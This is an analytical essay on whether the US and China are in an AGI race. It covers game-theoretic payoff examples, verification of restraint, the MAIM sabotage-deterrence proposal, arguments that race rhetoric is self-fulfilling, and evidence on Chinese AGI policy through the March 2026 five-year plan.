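Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between the two games. Suppose that winning alone is worth 10 to a country, mutual restraint is worth 6, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. An even race is worth 5 before counting the risk of catastrophe, because each side has a 50% chance of winning. A 20% risk of catastrophe reduces the value of racing by a fifth, and a 50% risk halves it.

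| What the country does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 6 | 0 |
| Races, with a 20% risk of catastrophe | 8 | 4 |
| Races, with a 50% risk of catastrophe | 5 | 2.5 |

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, a country whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 6 by holding back too and only 5 by racing, so the game is a trust dilemma. The change comes at 40%, where winning alone is worth exactly 6. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice even at very high risk, because holding back means losing. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore keep two countries from starting a race, but it may not stop one that has already begun.

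The 40% threshold depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If mutual restraint were worth 9, a risk above 10% would make holding back better. If it were worth only 3, because a treaty would probably collapse or delay valuable medicines, the threshold would be 70%. If human extinction were counted as worse than defeat, at minus 20, the threshold in the original example would fall to about 13%.

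Some people did think extinction was far worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity if the first atomic test burned up the atmosphere. But their argument does not require governments to share this view. They assume that a government counts conquest and extinction as equally bad, and show that it might then choose to race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, so building it is the smaller risk. By the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would make holding back the better choice.

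Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think the real situation is a trust dilemma, because the combined dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power make even winning alone worth little. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, winning alone 2, an even race 1 and losing 0. They chose these numbers to show the structure of the game, and a supporter of racing would not accept that winning alone is worth so little. Whether the race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on their argument about the dangers.

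Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same game in steps. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which winning alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, an even race 2 and losing 0. They lower the value of an even race to 1 because of the risks, then the value of winning alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing is still never worse than holding back. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence can reduce the dangers. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, but the final step still assumes that cooperation would work, which supporters of a race deny.

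### Whether either side could trust the other

In a trust dilemma, how confident a country must be in its rival before holding back depends on the risk of catastrophe. With the invented numbers, a country facing a 45% risk does better to hold back only if it is at least about 85% sure that its rival will do the same. The threshold falls to 71% at a 50% risk and to 20% at an 80% risk. This supports Katzke and Futerman's argument that verification can be imperfect because a race is so dangerous. But the argument works well only for people who already think the danger is extreme, because anyone who thinks it is moderate will want to be nearly certain that the rival will hold back.

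Arms control treaties are rare partly because inspectors who look closely enough to confirm that a country has not built a forbidden weapon may also learn which weapons it does have. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that agreements work best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones, and when neither the army nor the economy depends on it yet. AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because nobody would rely on the system yet and the project would need huge, separate data centres. They add auditors, whistleblowers and mechanisms built into the chips to the kind of outside monitoring that Patel had suggested.

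The idea that large data centres would reveal a country's attempt to build superintelligence was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now. By 2026 American companies were spending far more on data centres, and they can use the same kind of data centre to answer customers' questions and to train more capable models. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and governments and companies want to protect that information.

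Katzke and Futerman concede that restraint would also be harder to monitor if developers learned to train systems across many small sites or with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could therefore delay superintelligence by some years, but it would have to cover more and more people to last.

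The supporters' strongest reply is that China might not hold back even if the United States did. Aschenbrenner thought that either side could restart in secret and win before the other responded. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rational government has no reason to do this in a trust dilemma. But the two governments may face different dilemmas. If American leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 60% and Chinese leaders put it at 20%, the Americans face a trust dilemma and the Chinese a prisoner's dilemma. Good evidence that the Americans were holding back would then give Beijing more reason to race. An agreement has to make racing unattractive to the less worried government, which verification alone cannot do.

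Penalties might deter countries from breaking an agreement not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate verification, which shows whether a country is keeping its promise, from enforcement, which penalizes breaking it. They suggest heavy economic sanctions, but admit that few concrete proposals are strong enough for the stakes. They do not say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because they think no government is that predictable. They also think that one country's race makes the other's more likely. That is a fair answer to people who call the race inevitable. But if Washington already had good evidence of a secret Chinese project, it would need an answer to the question they leave open.

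### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The three reject such a project because it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). They expect rivals to sabotage it instead, and they propose using that threat as a form of enforcement that does not require a treaty.

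*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to damage its project before it succeeds, so it does not try. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, with physical strikes on data centres as a last resort. For example, if an American company let AI systems design their successors without human researchers, Chinese agents might quietly corrupt the work. If the company continued, Beijing could openly disable its computers and warn that missiles might follow.

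Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. Sabotage is practical for now because the largest data centres are hard to bury, AI companies are poorly protected against foreign governments, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

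Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make this situation less dangerous by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses. Their main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all of the research that produces better AI. They also propose inspections and ways to check where chips are, and they want countries to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as an escalation. These measures are meant to hold for some years, until countries can agree on something easier to verify.

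David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that in most forecasts it takes months or years, and that countries could choose an earlier warning sign. If Abecassis is right about the speed, an earlier warning sign would have to cover much of the AI research that companies already do.

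Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or rivals destroy it, so it may have little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make the racing country spend money on defences and avoid the riskiest methods. That makes MAIM more useful for slowing a project than for deterring a country from starting one. To deter a determined government, rivals would have to threaten more than its AI project, which brings back the risk of a larger war.

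Rehman and colleagues also warned that bad intelligence could lead to attacks on projects that were nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from superintelligence itself and clearer rules would reduce it. They are probably right that governments would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a public doctrine might also lead to more attacks by making them seem more acceptable.

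Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI itself may make sabotage harder, because a leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. Rivals would then have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing. Better algorithms might also let a country make progress without the huge data centres that rivals can see. The two authors conclude that deterrence may slow a race for a while but is unlikely to stop one for good, and they cannot say whether deterrence carries a higher risk of nuclear war than racing.

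Supporters of an American lead also object that the country in front would give up the most under MAIM, since it would have to leave its best data centres open to attack by a rival it expects to beat. They can also doubt, as Rendall and colleagues do, that China would attack a nuclear power over AI. If that doubt is right, MAIM fails, but so does much of Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, whereas if China would attack, the United States cannot race safely. A critic of MAIM who also warns that racing will cause a war has to explain why a threat serious enough to start one would not deter anyone.

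### What the winner does next

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote a short challenge to supporters of a race, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. He assumes that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China, and asks what it would do with that time. China would now know that AGI was possible, know more about how to build it and have every reason to hurry. Gwern considers several things the winner might do:

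- hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale;
- persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, and bomb China to enforce the ban;
- share or license the system to buy China off;
- do nothing, and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until China catches up.

Gwern compares this with the atomic bomb. The United States built it first, which ensured that the Soviet Union would want one too. He accepts that bombing Moscow before the Soviets could respond, as John von Neumann suggested, might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but no American government was going to do it. He thinks some supporters of an AI race likewise rely on plans for keeping the lead that their own country would refuse to carry out. He also doesn't count asking the new AGI for a better idea as a plan. Katzke and Futerman add that the nuclear race brought the United States closer to destruction than it had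 ever been. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

Aschenbrenner's deal with a losing China and Amodei's coalition are both answers to this. But both depend on a credible threat of force, so Gwern can fairly ask who would be willing to carry it out. He also assumes, though, that a one-year lead stays a one-year lead. If AI can do a decade of research in a year, the United States would be much further ahead by the time China reached the same level.

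Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect a smaller gap. A new system might easily defeat a rival that had only today's AI, but not one with a system nearly as good. The lead might have to be as large as fifteen generations of AI, which is hard to achieve when foreign governments can steal a finished model and catching up is often cheaper than advancing the frontier. An intelligence explosion could still produce such a lead, but they point out that it would also increase the risk of losing control, in which case no country would have the advantage.

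A more modest reply to Gwern is that a lead can be worth having even if it never ends the contest. Americans were safer in 1949 for having built the bomb than they would have been if only Stalin had one. That is a good argument for not falling far behind, but it gives less support to a crash programme, because a country that wants to avoid defeat can stay close to its rival without trying to finish first. The United States might also lose the race. Rendall and colleagues list this as one of the main dangers, since a contest that Washington started could end in the Chinese victory it was meant to prevent.

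### Safety research without an agreement

Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a country could share what it learns about keeping AI under control, even with a rival it does not trust, because no government wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Washington could do the same with AI safety research, which might also show Beijing that it was not trying to win regardless of the consequences. If one country found a reliable way to control advanced AI and published it, others would probably use it.

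The proposal to share safety methods with China is the hardest for supporters of a US lead to reject, because it does not depend on China holding back. They can still object that a lock does not make a nuclear weapon more destructive, whereas a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army and might let China deploy its systems sooner. It would be safer to start by sharing accident reports and tests for dangerous behaviour, which help others notice a problem but do less to improve their systems.

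## The case that talk of a race helps to cause one

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China could both hold back from building superintelligence if each trusted the other to do so. That trust depends partly on what the other country says. Other critics, many of them academics who study AI policy, argue that American talk of a race makes a real one more likely, even if China was not racing when the talk began.

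Essays and speeches can matter this much in a trust dilemma, where each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better to race whatever the other does. Suppose again that a race carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, so that a country should hold back only if it is at least 71% sure its rival will. If an American declaration cut Chinese leaders' confidence that the United States would hold back from 75% to 65%, they would do better to race, although nothing else had changed.

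The academic version of the argument began in November 2017, four months after China published its AI development plan. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of a race narrative as well as those of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety or a greater chance of conflict. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they wanted people to describe the rush to build powerful AI in ways that would encourage cooperation.

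The distinction is useful because talk of a race and an actual race can each occur without the other. A government might abandon a safety rule for fear of a rival that is not racing, and the Soviet Union began its atomic bomb programme without any public talk of a nuclear race. Most of the critics' case concerns how talk of a race might lead to an actual one.

### Signalling

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China asking what might make its government take AGI seriously. He found plenty of technical skill but little funding or political will for a race. Most people said they did not know what would change this, but one suggestion was a high-profile AI project led by the US government, especially one with the stated goal of American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily be self-defeating. He thought people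 who wanted to preserve the American lead should either keep quiet and hope nothing changed, or combine the project with much stricter export controls.

This argument should worry supporters of a US lead most, because it applies even if their goal is right. The evidence is thin, though, because it is a guess by some of the people Todd met about how their government would react to something that had not happened.

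The physicist Steve Hsu, who had long argued that China was overtaking the West, also came back from a trip in 2024 with the impression that Chinese leaders were not in a hurry. In a comment that Lovely reprinted under his article, Gwern summarised Hsu as saying that China expected to let the Americans go first and then catch up cheaply. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* calls this summary "somewhat lossy" and quotes Hsu's own account, which stresses his contacts' "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. People that confident may not panic over an American essay, but they might react differently to a large American programme that threatened to leave them behind for good.

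Signalling can carry two messages that critics do not always separate: that AGI would be extremely powerful, and that the United States intends to use it to dominate China. Beijing could learn the first from any impressive new AI system, but would learn the second mostly from what Americans say and do.

The effect of race talk also depends on who is speaking. Aschenbrenner was a private citizen and the USCC could only advise Congress, so Chinese officials could have dismissed both. They would find it harder to dismiss the White House, whose July 2025 action plan opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this opening made things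 very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

That remark is the most direct evidence of American words affecting a Chinese debate, but it is a single remark, reported second-hand. It concerns safety rules and does not show that anyone in Beijing decided to build AGI as a result.

A supporter of racing can accept the whole signalling argument and still want to race. As Gwern pointed out, a race is easy to win when only one side is running, so an American project might reach AGI first even if it eventually provoked a Chinese one. This reply works only if a lead of a year or two is enough.

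### Domestic politics

Talk of a race could also speed up American AI development even if China never reacted to it. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and a testing rule would delay new models by two weeks. The rule would shorten the lead by about 4%, which may be worthwhile if it catches a dangerous model. But if opponents can simply say that China will win, the rule may be rejected without anyone comparing the delay with the lead.

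An article on Lawfare argues that talk of a race turns marginal benefits into "categorical imperatives", so people don't weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks as they do with other technologies. It proposes defining American leadership as making AI more useful, reliable and safe, not only more capable. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* finds the race argument in debates about competition law, data privacy and government support for industry, and describes how it grew from an occasional talking point into an established position. Companies were using it against regulation by 2018, so the 2024 essays did not invent it. Sacks told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

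That is an exaggeration, since people have used the word "race" to defend opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while Trump's advisers cited it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Companies would also oppose expensive rules even if China were not a rival. Talk of a race gives them a better argument, but it is hard to tell how often that argument changes the result.

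Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, came close to making this point. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, which he wrote with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China, argues that American companies are mainly racing one another and using the "spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification. If so, the race could have started without talk of China, though that talk may still have made it faster and more reckless by weakening the case for rules.

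### Lost cooperation

Countries that fear the same accident have reason to cooperate, but politicians find this harder once they have described the other side as an enemy. Transformer reported that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. An American company that wants to share safety research with a Chinese laboratory can expect similar accusations.

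In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe several missed opportunities for cooperation. In February 2025 Chinese researchers, with government support, launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other countries had set up, and proposed a framework for cooperation. But the international network of such institutes had left Chinese institutions out, and the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. These government decisions are obstacles to cooperation, but officials might have made them for reasons that had nothing to do with AGI.

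*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects the rhetoric of an AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". This would make cooperation even harder, because an agreement on AI policy would not settle a conflict that people believe is between civilisations.

Supporters of a US lead reply that China's offers to cooperate may not be worth much. Lovely, who is sympathetic to the offers, warned that leaders have an incentive to exaggerate their willingness to act in the global interest. Talk of a race also hasn't made diplomacy impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union docked two spacecraft in orbit in 1975 while thousands of their missiles were aimed at each other. Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to Washington ended with both governments agreeing to hold talks on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super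 intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House had declared a race for dominance fourteen months earlier, and the talks might have come sooner without that rhetoric.

### Treating all AI as one threat

Securitisation theory gives the critics a more general explanation. He and Heeks reviewed the literature on a US–China "AI cold war" and found that officials and commentators had built this story largely by treating AI as a matter of national security and ideological competition. The critics they reviewed thought the story exaggerated China's abilities, served technology firms and defence contractors, and created "self-reinforced militarisation".

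An Oxford student of international relations made the fullest argument of this kind against Aschenbrenner and Amodei in early 2025. Aschenbrenner thought governments would inevitably treat superintelligence as a security matter. The student replied that governments can choose what to treat as a threat, and how. During the Cold War, governments distinguished long-range nuclear weapons meant for deterrence from smaller ones meant for the battlefield, which let them restrict one kind and keep the other. Similar distinctions in AI might let a government worry about military uses, or very rapid increases in ability, without treating every better chatbot as a Chinese advance.

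The student's main example was the American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Most of the alarm was about the company being Chinese, and much less was about its releasing a powerful model that anyone could download and modify, which would be just as dangerous coming from an American company. At about the same time, OpenAI rated its own o3-mini as a medium risk for acting autonomously. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, but the rating got far less attention. A government that judges AI dangers by the developer's nationality will miss some of the worst ones.

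Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a related point in a 2019 talk, *AGI*, dividing the supposed race into many competitions, including those for researchers, markets and military uses. Some of these are harmless, and he noted that competition can drive innovation.

The student also worried that no lead would be big enough. The United States was at its most powerful in the 1990s, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. If the goal is to set the rules for AI everywhere, each failure to make other countries comply becomes a reason to seek more dominance, and each attempt gives them more reason to resist.

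This part of the case is strongest on the details of policy and weaker on superintelligence, because a system that could disable China's nuclear weapons would threaten China whatever anyone called it. The student acknowledged that if there were a sharp jump between very capable AI and superintelligence, it would clearly be better for the United States to reach superintelligence before China. The student also thought it was probably too late to stop governments treating AI abilities as a security matter. How broadly they do so remains open.

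### The missile gap

Lovely compared the commission's report with the "missile gap", one of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead across the world. Defense Department officials and hawkish politicians warned of a gap in the Soviets' favour, and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about his rockets made the claim easier to believe. John F. Kennedy used it in the 1960 presidential campaign, which he won very narrowly. By the autumn of 1961, new intelligence, including satellite photographs, had shown that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

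The United States went ahead with a large build-up anyway and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union also built rapidly, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a lead it had not held in 1960.

The Soviets had their own reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the size of the American arsenal, so this sequence does not quite show a self-fulfilling prophecy. They were responding more to missiles than to speeches about them. The episode is better evidence of what race talk does at home, where a mistaken belief about a rival helped to justify an expensive programme that continued after the belief was corrected.

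Lovely's comparison best fits Jacob Helberg's unsupported claim that China was racing towards AGI. It fits the rest of the report less well, because the commissioners thought the United States was ahead and wanted it to stay ahead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, came closer to the old slogan when he spoke that month of a "compute gap".

Satellites could photograph missile sites and settle the argument over them within a few years. The argument about China concerns what its leaders intend and what its laboratories are training, which satellites cannot show. A false alarm about AGI might therefore last much longer, and a real Chinese programme would be harder to detect than missile sites were.

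### What would have happened without the talk

The critics have to show that talk of a race changed something. Their opponents can reasonably reply that if AI had kept improving and nobody in Washington had mentioned China, Chinese leaders would probably have drawn similar conclusions a little later. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to recognize the importance of AGI when AI could do the work of a software engineer, and a government with its own AI companies and intelligence services does not need an American essay to know when that has happened.

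The dates also support this reply, since the chip controls of October 2022 came well before the essays. China retaliated with measures that included limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes these limits as an attempt to disrupt supply chains. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese responses make each other more aggressive. On that account, the two governments' actions caused the race, and the essays of 2024 described a rivalry that already existed.

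The critics can answer that the controls came partly from earlier talk of a race. Transformer traces them to officials and advisers who had worked on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence or in related think tanks, and reports that they were motivated partly by worry about AGI. That is plausible, though the officials who announced the controls did not mention AGI. If so, ideas about a race influenced policy before 2024, but this is not evidence that Aschenbrenner or the USCC influenced it.

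The reply also needs to explain why silence would have been better. Congress will not pay to protect laboratories from Chinese spies unless someone tells it that the laboratories are worth protecting. People who warn that AI might cause human extinction are also telling every government how powerful AI could be, and few of the critics want them to stop. Silence can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

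This is a strong argument against Todd's advice to keep quiet. It is weaker against Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted people to change how they talk about powerful AI, not to stop talking about it. For example, a government can explain that its laboratories need better security without saying that it seeks to dominate the world.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps uses part of the critics' case to reach the opposite conclusion. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI, when neither side knows how close the other is and either may miscalculate, so getting through this period faster could make the world more stable. If she is right, vague talk is more dangerous than a race that both sides can see clearly. But moving faster would also leave less time for safety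 research, and a country might be most frightened just as the uncertainty ended.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, make a similar argument. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. But American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, and if China was still not racing to AGI about nine years later, such talk has been slow to cause a race. The critics' best answer is that most of the earlier talk was about leading in AI generally, and that the event Todd's contacts worried about, a state-led American AGI project with dominance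 as its stated goal, had not happened when he spoke to them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Both sides could agree that China had started a race and still disagree about why. Some evidence would help to decide between them.

| What happens | What it would support |
|---|---|
| China starts a state AGI programme soon after an American one, and its planning documents cite the American programme | Signalling |
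| China starts the same programme after a jump in AI ability, and its documents do not mention American plans | The view that Beijing would have woken up anyway |
| China starts it after tighter chip controls and cites its dependence on American technology | The view that measures matter more than talk |
| American officials drop a safety rule they had supported and give China as the reason | The domestic politics argument |
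| The two governments keep a safety agreement while both still talk of winning | The view that talk does little harm to cooperation |

A Chinese citation of the USCC would be helpful but not conclusive. Planners who already wanted an AGI programme might quote the USCC because a foreign threat makes it easier to get money, and planners who really were alarmed by the Americans might keep their reasons secret. Evidence from inside the Chinese debate would be better, such as an adviser who had opposed a crash programme and changed sides after reading the American plans.

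Timing can also mislead. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, so a change in Chinese policy that spring could have been a response to the new president or to the discovery that a Chinese company had nearly caught up with the Americans. In its latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths" for general AI. That is a small step towards making AGI a national goal, but the phrase includes no reason for it, so it cannot show whether American talk contributed.

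## Was China racing to build AGI?

In November 2024 Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, while critics of such talk feared it might start a race that did not yet exist. Both sides tend to ask one yes-or-no question, but there are at least four:

- Did Chinese companies want to build AGI?
- Did the Chinese state have a programme to build it?
- Was the state spending on the scale of a crash programme?
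- Did China's leaders believe that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage?

A company can aim for AGI while its government cares mainly about factories, and a government can pay for AGI research without hurrying, as several have done for decades with nuclear fusion. If Chinese companies wanted AGI but their government had other priorities, American companies faced some ambitious competitors, which is a much weaker reason for a crash programme than a rival state racing to build AGI.

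### Government plans before November 2024

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI development plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's numerical targets were for the size of the industry. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (then about $150 billion) by 2030. The plan also called for new laws, university courses and the use of AI in factories, hospitals, farms and the armed forces, but it set no date for a system as capable as a person.

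Some analysts still trace China's pursuit of AGI to this plan because of one phrase in a box of research topics. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, translates the phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina's translation uses "common AI" instead of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which does many tasks and need not match people at any of them.

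The Jamestown Foundation article also relies on the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means doing well on examples that were not in the training data, and even a spam filter needs it. A passage on combining human and machine intelligence supports the claim better, since it calls for systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but that is one research topic among dozens. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a 2025 essay that presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the "megaproject" that followed the plan spent about $300 million across many small studies.

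The evidence is better in particular cities. In 2020 Beijing's government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. In Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei announced a "general AI platform" in 2021. Zhu also became chief scientist of an institute there that is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of AI agents. Officials would use it to test policies, and the AI would learn from a simulated world instead of from text alone. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) concluded from this work and DeepSeek's success that the United States and China were in a race to AGI and that China's national government shared the goal.

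The Wuhan projects show that the Chinese state was paying for research aimed at AGI, but they were small. The city's main AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). If that figure uses the number format most common in AI training, in which an Nvidia A100 chip manages about 0.3 petaflops, the centre was as powerful as roughly 1,300 A100s. American companies were then building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of more advanced chips.

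National leaders first used the disputed term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, stressed its development. ChinaTalk's sceptic points to a People's Daily article from a couple of months later that explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. The industry ministry then made it a funding priority alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, with projects that aimed for data centres of 1,024 chips by 2025. The city of Beijing promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province held a competition with more than 300 teams. Most of the uses they had in mind were practical, such as medicine, city management and self-driving cars.

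In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform that promised a system for overseeing AI safety. The promise takes up half a sentence, next to another on cybersecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the promise could cover anything from political censorship to loss of control. The decision shows that leaders thought AI risky enough to supervise, but they could have thought so whether or not they were racing to build AGI. Washington was also writing AI safety policy that year.

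### DeepSeek and the other companies

Several Chinese founders stated their aims more plainly than any official did. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI spoke of research on superintelligence and "superalignment", the name of Aschenbrenner's old team at OpenAI. In early 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was his company's ultimate goal. His reason was commercial. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world.

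According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Liang and Wu are exceptions, and most Chinese developers talk less about AGI and compete on other measures. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Moonshot had raised $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick profits.

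DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 was stronger evidence of what Chinese companies could do than of what they wanted. It was also little evidence about a state programme, because DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its work and it had no outside investors. R1 did change some minds in China. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known investor, had dismissed believers in AGI as delusional a year earlier, but in February 2025 he said DeepSeek was "almost" making him believe in it.

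Within weeks Liang had met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. This was an obvious moment to start a national AGI project if the government wanted one. Instead, the government's annual work report that spring repeated an existing slogan, "AI Plus", and promised wider use of large models, including in phones and computers. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD. The seating is weak evidence of policy, but the work report is stronger evidence because officials across the country have to carry it out.

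### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council's August 2025 directive on AI Plus covers science, industry, consumer goods, education, health care and government, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. *The AI Plus initiative*, by Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, notes that the directive never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It attributes the directive's priorities to demography. China's population is likely to fall by 100 to 200 million by 2050, and by 2035 almost a third of its people will be over 60. Because the government expects to lose so many workers, it wants machines that will soon raise productivity in as many workplaces as possible.

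The Jamestown Foundation article treats the same directive as proof that AGI had become a national goal. It argues that the Party wants both to spread AI and to advance it, because deployment brings growth and political support while research brings independence from foreign technology. That is a reasonable account of Chinese policy, and it rightly warns against treating an interest in using AI in factories as a lack of interest in research. But the article concludes that AGI is the goal by counting the directive's references to AI agents and large models as "applied AGI", a definition that would make almost any modern AI policy an AGI policy, including most American ones.

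The five-year plan of March 2026, which sets priorities to 2030, did use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, promising to "explore" paths to it. The promise ends a sentence that encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents and robots that learn from the physical world. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the same Chinese words were in the 2017 plan and may still mean general-purpose AI. According to a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

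AI as a whole has become far more important to the planners. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also found language of rivalry, including "fierce international competition" and a military phrase about storming fortified positions. This is good evidence that China is competing hard in AI. AGI is part of that competition, but the plan's verb for it is "explore", which is cautious compared with the "accelerate" used for many other goals.

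### Chinese and American spending

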